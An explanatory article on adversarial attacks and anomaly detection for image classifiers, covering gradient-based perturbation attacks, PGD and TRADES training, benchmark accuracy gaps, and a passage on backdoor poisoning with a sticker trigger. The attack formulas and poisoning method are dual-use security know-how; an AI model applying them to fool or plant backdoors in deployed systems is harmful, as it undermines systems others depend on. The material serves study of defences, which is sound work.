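# Anomaly detection and adversarial robustness in neural networks: what the defences cost and why few deploy them

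## What the two defences do and how their costs are counted

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to answer correctly when someone has deliberately altered its input. Anomaly detection, also known as out-of-distribution detection, flags inputs that do not resemble the network's training data. Engineers want robustness in systems that people have a reason to fool, such as malware filters. They want anomaly detection in systems that will eventually receive unfamiliar inputs, such as a diagnostic model used on patients with a disease absent from its training data. Both defences reduce accuracy, cause interruptions or require more computing, and people often give these drawbacks as the reason for leaving them out.

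Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and produces one score for each possible class. The last step, called the softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives shares that add up to 100%. The class with the largest share is the network's answer, and users tend to read that share as the network's confidence.

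That reading can fail on two kinds of input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) slightly raised or lowered every pixel value in a photograph of a panda. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the pictures, reports that the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person sees no difference between the two.

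The trick lies in the choice of direction. Training adjusts a network's parameters θ so as to lower a cost J, which measures how wrong the network is about an input x with correct label y. The attack leaves the parameters alone and asks how J responds to each input value. It then moves every value by the same small step ε in whichever direction makes J larger:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear score, a weighted sum of the inputs. If there are n inputs and the average weight has size m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 10.5, which multiplies the odds by more than 30,000 after the softmax. Random noise of the same strength changes the score very little because its effects mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not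 linear, are close enough for the calculation to hold.

The other kind of problem input belongs to none of the network's classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. Its average confidence was 92% on typeset characters from a separate collection. The softmax has to divide 100% among the ten digits, with no option for "none of these".

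KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* distinguishes the two cases, using "adversarial example" for a modified real input and "rubbish class example" for an input that should not belong to any class. A robust model should still classify the altered panda as a panda. The noise has no correct label, so the best a system can do is decline to answer or call a person.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

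No model resists an attacker who may change anything, since the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the public leaderboard that most work on image classifiers now uses. It assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attacker) and may make any change to an image up to a set size, the perturbation budget ε.

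Researchers commonly measure the size of a change in two ways. One, the l-infinity measure, is the largest change to any single value. An image file normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by as much as eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The leaderboard applies this budget to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and 4/255 to ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

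The l2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the usual budget for the CIFAR sets is 0.5. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values, and this budget allows a change of a little over two steps in every value or about 127 steps in a single one. For most purposes, the l2 test is the milder of the two.

The panda attack shows how much such details can matter. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the attack's changes were too small to store in a standard 8-bit image file. Such a file can store a change of eight whole steps, but to use the panda attack's smaller changes, an attacker would need to control the numbers entering the network, which takes more access than uploading a picture.

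Small budgets also exclude much of what real attackers do. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out that malware doesn't need to resemble a harmless program if it gets past the detector, and that someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient.

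Once the threat model is fixed, researchers measure a model's clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because that would mean checking every permitted change. Researchers instead attack the model and count the inputs it still gets right. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might have caused more errors. A weak or badly tuned attack can make a fragile model look robust, and a number of published defences owed their good results to this.

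AutoAttack is the accepted remedy. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that have withstood the ones before:

- The first two repeat a small gradient step many times, staying within the budget and adjusting the step size automatically. They differ in the measure of error that they push up.
- The third looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong answer.
- The fourth makes no use of gradients and works only from the model's outputs.

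An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. AutoAttack seems to miss little on the kind of model it was designed for. The top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, and the best attack then known lowered the robust accuracy only to 66.56%. But Croce and colleagues exclude from the leaderboard models that behave randomly, block gradients, or run an optimisation on each input, because these features can defeat a standard attack without making the model much harder to fool. Testing such defences requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

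Neither figure shows how much the defence lowers clean accuracy. If a robust model has 84% clean accuracy, the defence could have lowered it by two points or ten. Measuring the loss requires a standard model, a network trained in the usual way on the same task with no defence. The accuracy gap is the defended model's clean accuracy minus the standard model's, in percentage points, so a negative gap is a loss. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, complains that papers on robustness seldom report this gap.

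### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

An anomaly detector gives each input a score, higher for stranger inputs, and flags those above a threshold. The simplest one uses what the classifier has already computed. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) writes the rule for flagging an input x as −max f(x) > c, where max f(x) is the largest softmax share and c is the threshold. If c is −0.8, the detector flags every input on which the classifier is less than 80% confident. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this rule, and five years later *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

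The detector works even though noise gets 91% confidence, because genuine digits mostly get more. The confidence figure alone is a poor guide, but ranking inputs by confidence is informative, and the detector needs only that ranking and a sensible threshold.

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of anomalous or hostile inputs it lets through. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Accuracy is misleading when anomalies are rare: if one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

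Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier that had to tell its own test pictures from photographs of scenes, and 85% for the digit classifier when the anomalies were typeset characters. The figure was only 61% for a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and shown weblogs, which read much like newspapers.

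An AUROC of 95% does not mean 5% false alarms. It averages over thresholds that nobody would use, and it takes no account of how rare anomalies are, whereas a working system has one threshold and a particular stream of traffic. (Many papers quote a figure called FPR95 as well, to which different authors give two opposite meanings.)

### Four kinds of cost

The accuracy gap measures the accuracy lost when a defended model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs that a standard model would have got right.

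False alarms are a different kind of drawback, because the system interrupts even though the classifier may have been right. Someone has to review the flagged input, or a machine stops. Hendrycks and colleagues add a slower effect, alarm fatigue, in which operators who see too many false alarms stop paying attention to any alarms. In language models, the equivalent of a false alarm is over-refusal, where the system declines or blocks a harmless request. A company can reduce the harm by falling back to a less capable model instead of refusing the flagged request, but the user then gets a worse answer.

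Adversarial training, the main way of making a model robust, also adds computation during training. It trains the model on inputs altered to fool it, with their correct labels attached. The training procedure has to generate new altered inputs as the network changes, and an attack of ten gradient steps adds ten passes through the network to each training step. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the earliest version was impractical because it solved a computationally demanding optimisation problem for every example. They developed their one-step attack partly to reduce this computation.

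The fourth cost is the extra computation or delay for each input the system processes. An adversarially trained network is no slower than a standard one of the same size. A detector that uses the softmax output adds almost no computation, but one that runs a second network, or runs the same network many times, can add a great deal.

Adversarial training and anomaly detection have different drawbacks because they act on different things. Adversarial training changes the model's parameters, so the loss of accuracy affects every user, including those nobody is attacking, and an operator cannot turn it off when attacks are unlikely. Most anomaly detectors only read from the model and leave it unchanged. An input that passes the detector gets the same answer it would have got without it, and the operator can adjust the threshold or remove the detector later.

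On a million ordinary images, an accuracy gap of −5 points means 50,000 more wrong answers, most of which nobody will notice. A false alarm rate of 5% means 50,000 interruptions, but the classifier's answer is still available for each flagged image. Which is worse depends on how much harm an unnoticed error does and how much a reviewer's time costs.

### The argument from capability costs

In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside surveyed research problems in AI safety for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. They wanted to avoid work that would also make AI systems more capable in general, so they checked each problem for this, and adversarial robustness clearly met their condition. In image recognition, they wrote, adversarial training "currently dramatically reduces vanilla classification accuracy", where "vanilla" accuracy is accuracy in ordinary use, without attacks.

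The same fact reappears further down as an objection. The objection is that robustness methods greatly reduce general capability, that robustness is anticorrelated with capability rather than independent of it, and that the loss could remain large even though researchers keep reducing it. Hendrycks and Woodside list this among criticisms they say they do not necessarily share, so it is fairer to call it an argument they reported than a position they held. They list no such criticism of anomaly detection, where most work tries to extract better scores from fixed models and so leaves capability unchanged.

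Some evidence supported the objection at the time. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI described a "robustness tax" and measured it in years. A leading defence of 2022 reached 84% clean accuracy on ImageNet, which undefended models had reached in 2018.

"Anticorrelated" is a stronger claim than "costly", however, and it does not hold everywhere. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples, its error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. The task was easy and the attack took only one step, so this is weak evidence about photographs. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves noted that adversarial examples written by people seemed to make text models more capable. The objection applies best to image classifiers under attacks that make small changes to the image, and most of the measurements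 also come from these systems.

The first question is how large each kind of cost is now, four years on, for each defence. For adversarially trained image classifiers, Bunzel puts the average loss at 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and budget, compared with standard models of the same or a similar design. The second question is whether costs of that size explain why so few organisations use the defences. Bunzel thinks a two-point loss might be accepted as an insurance premium, while a ten-point loss could make a model unusable in production. This is plausible, but it assumes that the organisation has weighed the loss against the risk of attack. An organisation that has never knowingly met an attacker, or that doubts the defence would stop one, has reason to leave it out even if using it had no costs.

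## Adversarial training and the accuracy it loses

Ordinary training searches for parameters θ that make the cost J low on the training images. Adversarial training searches for parameters that keep J low after an attacker has made the most harmful change the threat model allows. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe this as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

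Here δ is the attacker's change to the image, which may move each colour value by at most ε, and E is the average over the training set. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the δ that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by adjusting θ so that the network classifies even those altered images correctly.

Nobody can solve the inner task exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step panda attack in smaller steps. One training step, with K attack steps inside it, goes like this:

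1. Take a batch of images and add random noise to each, staying within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the colour values, and move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises J.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Any value that has moved further than ε from the original returns to the limit, and any value that an image cannot hold returns to the valid range.
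4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times.
5. Update the parameters so as to lower J on the altered images, using their original labels.

With Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 amount to:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)) )

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) uses the common settings of ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. With these settings, a colour value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128. Suppose the noise moves it to 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. The gradient may also change direction between steps, because all the other values have moved too. A single large step would miss that, so several small steps usually find a more harmful change.

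### Training compute

To get a gradient, the computer runs the batch forward through the network and then propagates the error backward, which together count as one pass. Ordinary training makes one pass per batch and uses the result to update the parameters. PGD training makes K passes to alter the images and one more to update the parameters, for a total of K + 1. With K = 10, a one-day training run would take about eleven days.

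The compute figures in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) fit this count. Compared with one attack step, two steps took 1.5 times as much compute and three took twice as much, as expected if the passes rise from two to three to four. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that robust training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Memory also constrains large models. Wang, Ding and Wang reduce memory use by updating only about 5% of a pretrained network's parameters, but their method saves no computation because it still computes the full gradient.

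The obvious way to reduce computation is to set K = 1, which takes two passes instead of eleven. But this can cause a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few rounds of training, the network's accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost zero, while its accuracy against the single-step attack rises sharply, sometimes above its clean accuracy.

Teymourian and colleagues trained such a network with single steps of 8/255, then tested it on steps of other lengths in the same direction. It did well at 6/255 and badly at 2/255. The network had learned to answer correctly roughly where the training attack landed, but had not become robust between there and the original input. Clean accuracy doesn't fall, so a developer who monitors only that and accuracy under the single-step attack won't notice the failure.

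Several remedies make the attack less predictable, for instance with a random starting point or a varying step length. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it. If the two stop pointing the same way, the loss surface has become sharply curved and collapse is near. Training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation. Their method uses a related measurement to adjust the step length.

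At the usual budget of 8/255, a good single-step method now loses very little robust accuracy compared with ten-step training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small network on CIFAR-100. At 8/255, a single-step method with added noise reached 22.68% robust accuracy, and ten-step training reached 23.78%. At 16/255 the figures were 10.30% and 10.93%. At 32/255 the single-step method fell to 0.00%, but ten-step training reached only 4.13%, which would be of little use.

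Another shortcut, called "free" adversarial training, removes the overhead of the attack by using each gradient both to alter the images and to update the parameters. RobustBench lists it with 86.11% clean and 41.47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The original multi-step method scored 87.14% and 44.04% with the same network design.

Wang, Li and colleagues reduced compute in a different way, and at a far larger scale. They did most of the training on shrunken images with one or two attack steps, then finished with a short period of three-step training on full-size images. In a small trial, using one step instead of three in the long first stage halved that stage's compute, left robust accuracy unchanged at 52.5% and raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 73.0%. They then trained a billion-parameter network on a dataset of more than a billion images. This took about 12 times the compute of the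 previous record holder on ImageNet, and they estimate it would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts.

Adversarial training requires extra computation, but only once per model. For a small network, an organisation can choose a method that no more than doubles the training computation. The loss of accuracy on clean inputs is harder to avoid.

### TRADES and the weight β

The PGD objective trains only on altered images and gives accuracy on unaltered ones no weight of its own. TRADES, an objective published in 2019, separates the two:

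min_θ E[ J(θ, x, y) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) is the set of softmax shares that the network gives the clean image, and p(x + δ) is the set it gives the altered one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the classes of p(x) · ln( p(x) / p(x + δ) ). It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they separate. The second term penalises the network for changing its answer, whether or not the original answer was right, because it doesn't use the correct label.

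The weight β sets how much such changes matter. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on a clean image and 50% after the attack. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.37. The weighted divergence is about three and a half times the clean loss with β = 1 and 21 times with β = 6, so at the higher weight training will mostly keep the answer stable.

RobustBench shows the exchange on one network design. The 2019 TRADES model has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it gets 2.2 points fewer clean images right than the original PGD model and 9 points more attacked ones. (Its training budget was very slightly smaller, at 7.9/255.)

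Raising β does not always buy robustness, however. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied it on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other:

| β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 95.21 | 94.35 | 94.07 | 93.39 | 93.07 |
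| Robust accuracy (%) | 71.22 | 71.31 | 71.06 | 70.98 | 70.69 |

Raising the setting from 2 to 3 makes the network misclassify 86 more clean images in the 10,000-image test set and correctly classify nine more attacked ones. Above 3, both clean and robust accuracy fall. Wu and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that 5 gave the best robust accuracy with a different kind of network. Copying that setting here would have lowered clean accuracy by almost two points without improving robust accuracy, so some of the published accuracy loss may come from poor tuning.

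### The gaps in VanillaBench

Bunzel released VanillaBench in July 2026 to supply the accuracy gaps that papers on robustness leave out. It covers 186 defended models from RobustBench in four tracks, and Bunzel compared each model with several standard ones:

- From Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, Bunzel took the best standard accuracy on each dataset, the median, and the median of the ten best. He worked these out once for all entries and once without those flagged as using extra training data.
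- To allow for progress over time, he took the best standard model published up to the year of the defended one.
- To isolate the effect of the training, he looked up a standard model with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and size of layers. Where he found no published figure, he used a related architecture as a proxy.

The table gives averages over all the models in each track. The gaps are in percentage points and use all Papers with Code entries.

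| | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 87.49 | 91.79 | 66.61 | 73.12 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 53.44 | 76.36 | 32.12 | 46.69 |
| Gap to best standard model | −12.01 | −7.71 | −29.47 | −17.88 |
| Gap to median of ten best | −11.79 | −7.50 | −27.19 | −16.73 |
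| Gap to median standard model | −11.41 | −7.11 | −24.34 | −9.48 |
| Gap to best up to that year | −11.92 | −7.70 | −29.40 | −17.76 |
| Gap to same or related architecture | −7.59 | −3.50 | −17.47 | −8.52 |
| Gap to same architecture only | −7.92 | −4.04 | −13.96 | −8.52 |

Adversarially trained models lose an average of 7.7 to 29.5 points of accuracy compared with the best standard model, and 4.0 to 14.0 points compared with a standard model of the same architecture. The first range is higher because robustness researchers often use architectures that were never the most accurate available, so adversarial training doesn't cause the extra loss. But a company that could otherwise run the best standard model would still lose the whole amount.

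On CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss is nearly the same whether defended models are compared with the best standard model or the median one, since most published standard models score close to 99%. On ImageNet, the loss is 17.9 points against the best and 9.5 against the median, because standard models there range from 38.1% to 91.0%. Comparing each defended model only with the standard models available at the time makes almost no difference on any dataset. The best standard models date from 2019 and 2020 for the CIFAR sets and from 2022 for ImageNet, so they were already available when most defended models were published.

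Excluding entries that used extra training data also changes the averages by about a point at most, but the filter seems unreliable. The best ImageNet result without extra data is listed as 91.00%, the same figure as the overall record, which belongs to CoCa, a model trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet.

### Errors and weak references

Of the 184 models with an architecture match, 94 are matched only to a proxy. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a network of 70 layers at 16 times the basic width, is a version with 40 layers at 8 times the basic width. The larger network would probably score higher than the proxy under standard training, so using the proxy makes the accuracy loss look too small. This explains why the most robust model in the l2 track scores 0.17 points above the proxy used as its standard counterpart.

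For CIFAR-100, the proxies shift the average in the opposite direction, apparently because of an error. The track's most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel lists as 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference of 95.34%, which is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The largest loss in the track, 34.48 points, implies the same wrong reference. Nine of the 38 models contain this architecture. If all nine have the wrong reference, replacing it with the 80.75% that Bunzel uses for a smaller WideResNet lowers the track's average loss from 17.5 points to about 14.0. The ten exact matches have an average loss of 13.96 points, which is the figure to use.

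Exact matches have problems too. Bunzel's standard accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is 96.00%, but RobustBench lists 94.78% for a standardly trained model of the same architecture. Differences in the training recipe alone can therefore change the accuracy gap by more than a percentage point. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately took the standard accuracies from original training recipes rather than later, improved ones, which makes the accuracy loss look smaller for defended models that used newer methods. One of these models is 0.39 points more accurate than its reference. He also counts all 30 ImageNet models as exact matches, although some have a modified first stage.

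Several figure captions contradict the tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the ten most robust models average 93.65%. Another gives a standard reference of 93.58% for ImageNet, which is higher than the best result in the study's data. The tables agree with RobustBench where the two overlap, so the captions are probably left over from an earlier version.

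The averages also include defences that failed. Four of the 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 track have less than 2% robust accuracy, and a fifth, a small network with a mathematical guarantee, has only 44.73% clean accuracy. Removing all five would raise the average clean accuracy by 0.3 points, but they distort the extremes. The smallest loss among the exact matches in that track, 2.18 points, comes from a network with 1.35% robust accuracy.

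Old models distort the averages more. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best standard accuracy rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%. The gap between them fell from 25 points to under 14. Someone choosing a model today would not pick one from 2019, so the recent exact matches are more informative than the mean:

| Dataset and architecture | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gap to same architecture |
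|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 93.69 | 63.89 | −2.31 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2024) | 92.16 | 67.73 | −3.84 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 (2024) | 73.85 | 39.18 | −6.90 |

These losses are about half the track averages or less. They also slightly understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because all three models, unlike the standard models they are compared with, learned from millions of synthetic images.

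### The most robust models

In all four VanillaBench tracks, the most robust model is an adversarially trained network with one operation added after training to remove small variations in its internal signals. In the main CIFAR-10 track, its accuracy is 93.60% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

On RobustBench, that robust accuracy drops to 73.10% under an adaptive attack that replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The model now ranks second, behind the network it was built from, which has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of a second CIFAR-10 model with the same addition fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, again below that of its base network. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, and the base network leads there too, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

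In all three cases, the addition brought no extra robustness once the attacker accounted for it. VanillaBench doesn't reflect this because it uses the AutoAttack figures. Its top models for the l2 track and for ImageNet have the same addition, so their robust accuracies may also be too high. The clean accuracies, and therefore the gaps, are unaffected.

The newest model in VanillaBench dates from 2024, and the benchmark omits better models reported by at least two groups. Wu and colleagues trained large vision transformers for the CIFAR datasets, and Wang, Li and colleagues' billion-parameter network is also a vision transformer. The table compares these with VanillaBench's top models. Each cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the gap to the best standard model, using the same standard accuracies throughout.

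| Track | Top model in VanillaBench | Model it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 93.60 / 75.28 / −5.90 | 95.76 / 74.97 / −3.74 (Wu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 95.51 / 87.28 / −3.99 | 97.00 / 86.06 / −2.50 (Wu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 75.13 / 44.78 / −20.95 | 82.45 / 44.07 / −13.63 (Wu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 78.80 / 62.12 / −12.20 | 83.9 / 71.0 / −7.1 (Wang, Li and colleagues) |

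Both groups ran AutoAttack themselves, and their models are not on the leaderboard pages for CIFAR or in VanillaBench's ImageNet track. If the results hold, the accuracy lost relative to the best standard model has fallen by between a third and two fifths in every track. Neither group reports results for a standard model with the same architecture and training data, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from adversarial training.

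The improvements took a great deal of computation. Wu and colleagues trained their larger network for 2,000 rounds and got 94.75% clean and 72.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Extending the training to 10,000 rounds raised these to 95.76% and 74.97%. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues improved on the previous record by 5 points of clean accuracy and 11.4 points of robust accuracy, using 12 times the compute and a far larger dataset. Organisations that can afford more computation and data may therefore be able to reduce the loss of accuracy.

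This also weakens the objection that more robust models tend to be less capable. With a fixed network and fixed data, training harder for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy, as the comparison of TRADES with PGD showed. But as networks grew and training data multiplied between 2018 and 2024, the best CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard improved from 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy to 93.68% and 73.71%.

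Robust accuracy remains low. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench misclassifies a quarter of ordinary images, and an attacker with full knowledge of the model can raise its error rate to 57%. Giving up some accuracy on ordinary images still does not produce a model that reliably withstands attack.

### Uneven losses and backdoors

An average loss in accuracy doesn't show which classes are affected. If ten classes are equally common, a five-point average loss could be five points in every class, or 50 points in one and none in the others. VanillaBench and RobustBench report only overall accuracy, so an organisation that cares about one class, say pedestrians, would have to measure the loss for that class itself.

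Adversarial training can also make a network easier to compromise through its training data. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples carrying a small mark, or trigger, so that the finished network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. In 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, added a small sticker to the corner of 5% of their training images. The marked images all came from the class they wanted the network to answer, and kept their correct labels. They then trained the same architecture with and without adversarial training and counted how often the sticker produced the chosen answer:

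| Dataset | Backdoor success, standard training (%) | Backdoor success, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 65.4 |

Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, which an attacker could easily alter, and to rely on conspicuous ones. A sticker that always accompanies one class is conspicuous and highly predictive, so the network learns it readily. Even when they marked only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%.

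The experiment also gives a controlled measure of the accuracy gap, because one group trained both versions of each network on the same data. Clean accuracy fell by 10.7 points on CIFAR-10, from 90% to 79.3%, and by 16.9 points on ImageNet, from 72.4% to 55.5%. These losses are far larger than those of recent models, and they show how much accuracy the method lost in 2020 without extra data or very large networks.

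The backdoor result matters most to organisations that train on images collected from the public, because a stranger can plant examples among them. It is also a reason to check the finished network, not just the data. Two methods for screening training data found only about half of the marked images when Weng and colleagues used them with adversarially trained networks. A method that looks for triggers in the finished network and retrains it to ignore them worked much better, cutting the sticker's success rate from 99.9% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.4% to 1.1% on ImageNet.

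## Why robust models lose accuracy and how much can be recovered

Adversarially trained classifiers lose accuracy on ordinary inputs, and researchers disagree about whether this is avoidable. One possible explanation is that standard models get some of their accuracy from patterns that an attacker can always reverse, so a robust model must give up that accuracy. Another is that today's training methods and datasets are inadequate, and better ones should recover the loss.

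### A task on which the two accuracies conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no classifier can have both. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers, or features:

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

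With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the same sign 99.87% of the time, because its mean is 0.03 on the correct side of zero and its standard deviation is 0.01. A standard model will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.06, can push each weak feature against the label, moving its mean from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. Their average is then right 0.13% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

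Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, this attacker can hold its robust accuracy to at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19 times δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a δ of 1%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

A count over 10,000 inputs shows where the limit comes from. The first feature is wrong on 500 of them. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it gets at least 400 of those 500 right, which means that it sides with the weak features against the first one at least 80% of the time. The attacker then reverses the weak features on the other 9,500 inputs. Each of these now looks just like an input from the opposite class whose first feature happens to be wrong, so the classifier again sides with the weak features at least 80%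 of the time, and this time it is mistaken. At most 1,900 correct answers remain, or 19%. (On the original 500, every feature now points to the wrong class, so a classifier that made all its errors there gets none right.)

On this task, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the first feature. Raising clean accuracy from 96% to 100% lowers the limit from 76% to zero. More data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is part of the task itself.

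The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that recognising photographs is one of them. It sets no limit if the first feature is always right or if the budget is below 2η. Tsipras and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored them. When they trained standard classifiers on more and more of these pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. These results support their explanation for a simple classifier on an easy dataset, but don't show how much of the loss it explains in a deep network.

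### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some perturbation within the allowed budget. On CIFAR-10, the original PGD model has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%. Six years later, the leading 2024 model on RobustBench had cut both by about half, to 6.32% and 19.97%.

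The equation holds for every classifier, so it can't show that reducing one error must increase the other. Zhang and colleagues gave a separate example in which it does. They divided a line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε, with the two classes alternating from strip to strip. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. Because the classes touch, the most robust classifier gives the same answer everywhere, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

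The division still has a practical use. It led Zhang and colleagues to TRADES, whose two terms correspond to the two errors.

### The distance between real classes

Whether photographs resemble those strips depends on how close together the classes lie. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this in four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, the two most similar training images from different classes differ by 0.212, or about 54 of the 255 steps, in the colour value where they differ most. Under the usual limit, an attacker can change each value by eight steps, so the regions an attacker can reach from two images can overlap only if the images are within 16 steps of each other. The smallest gap in the four datasets was about 24 steps, between photographs of house numbers, after Yang and colleagues removed three duplicate or very noisy examples.

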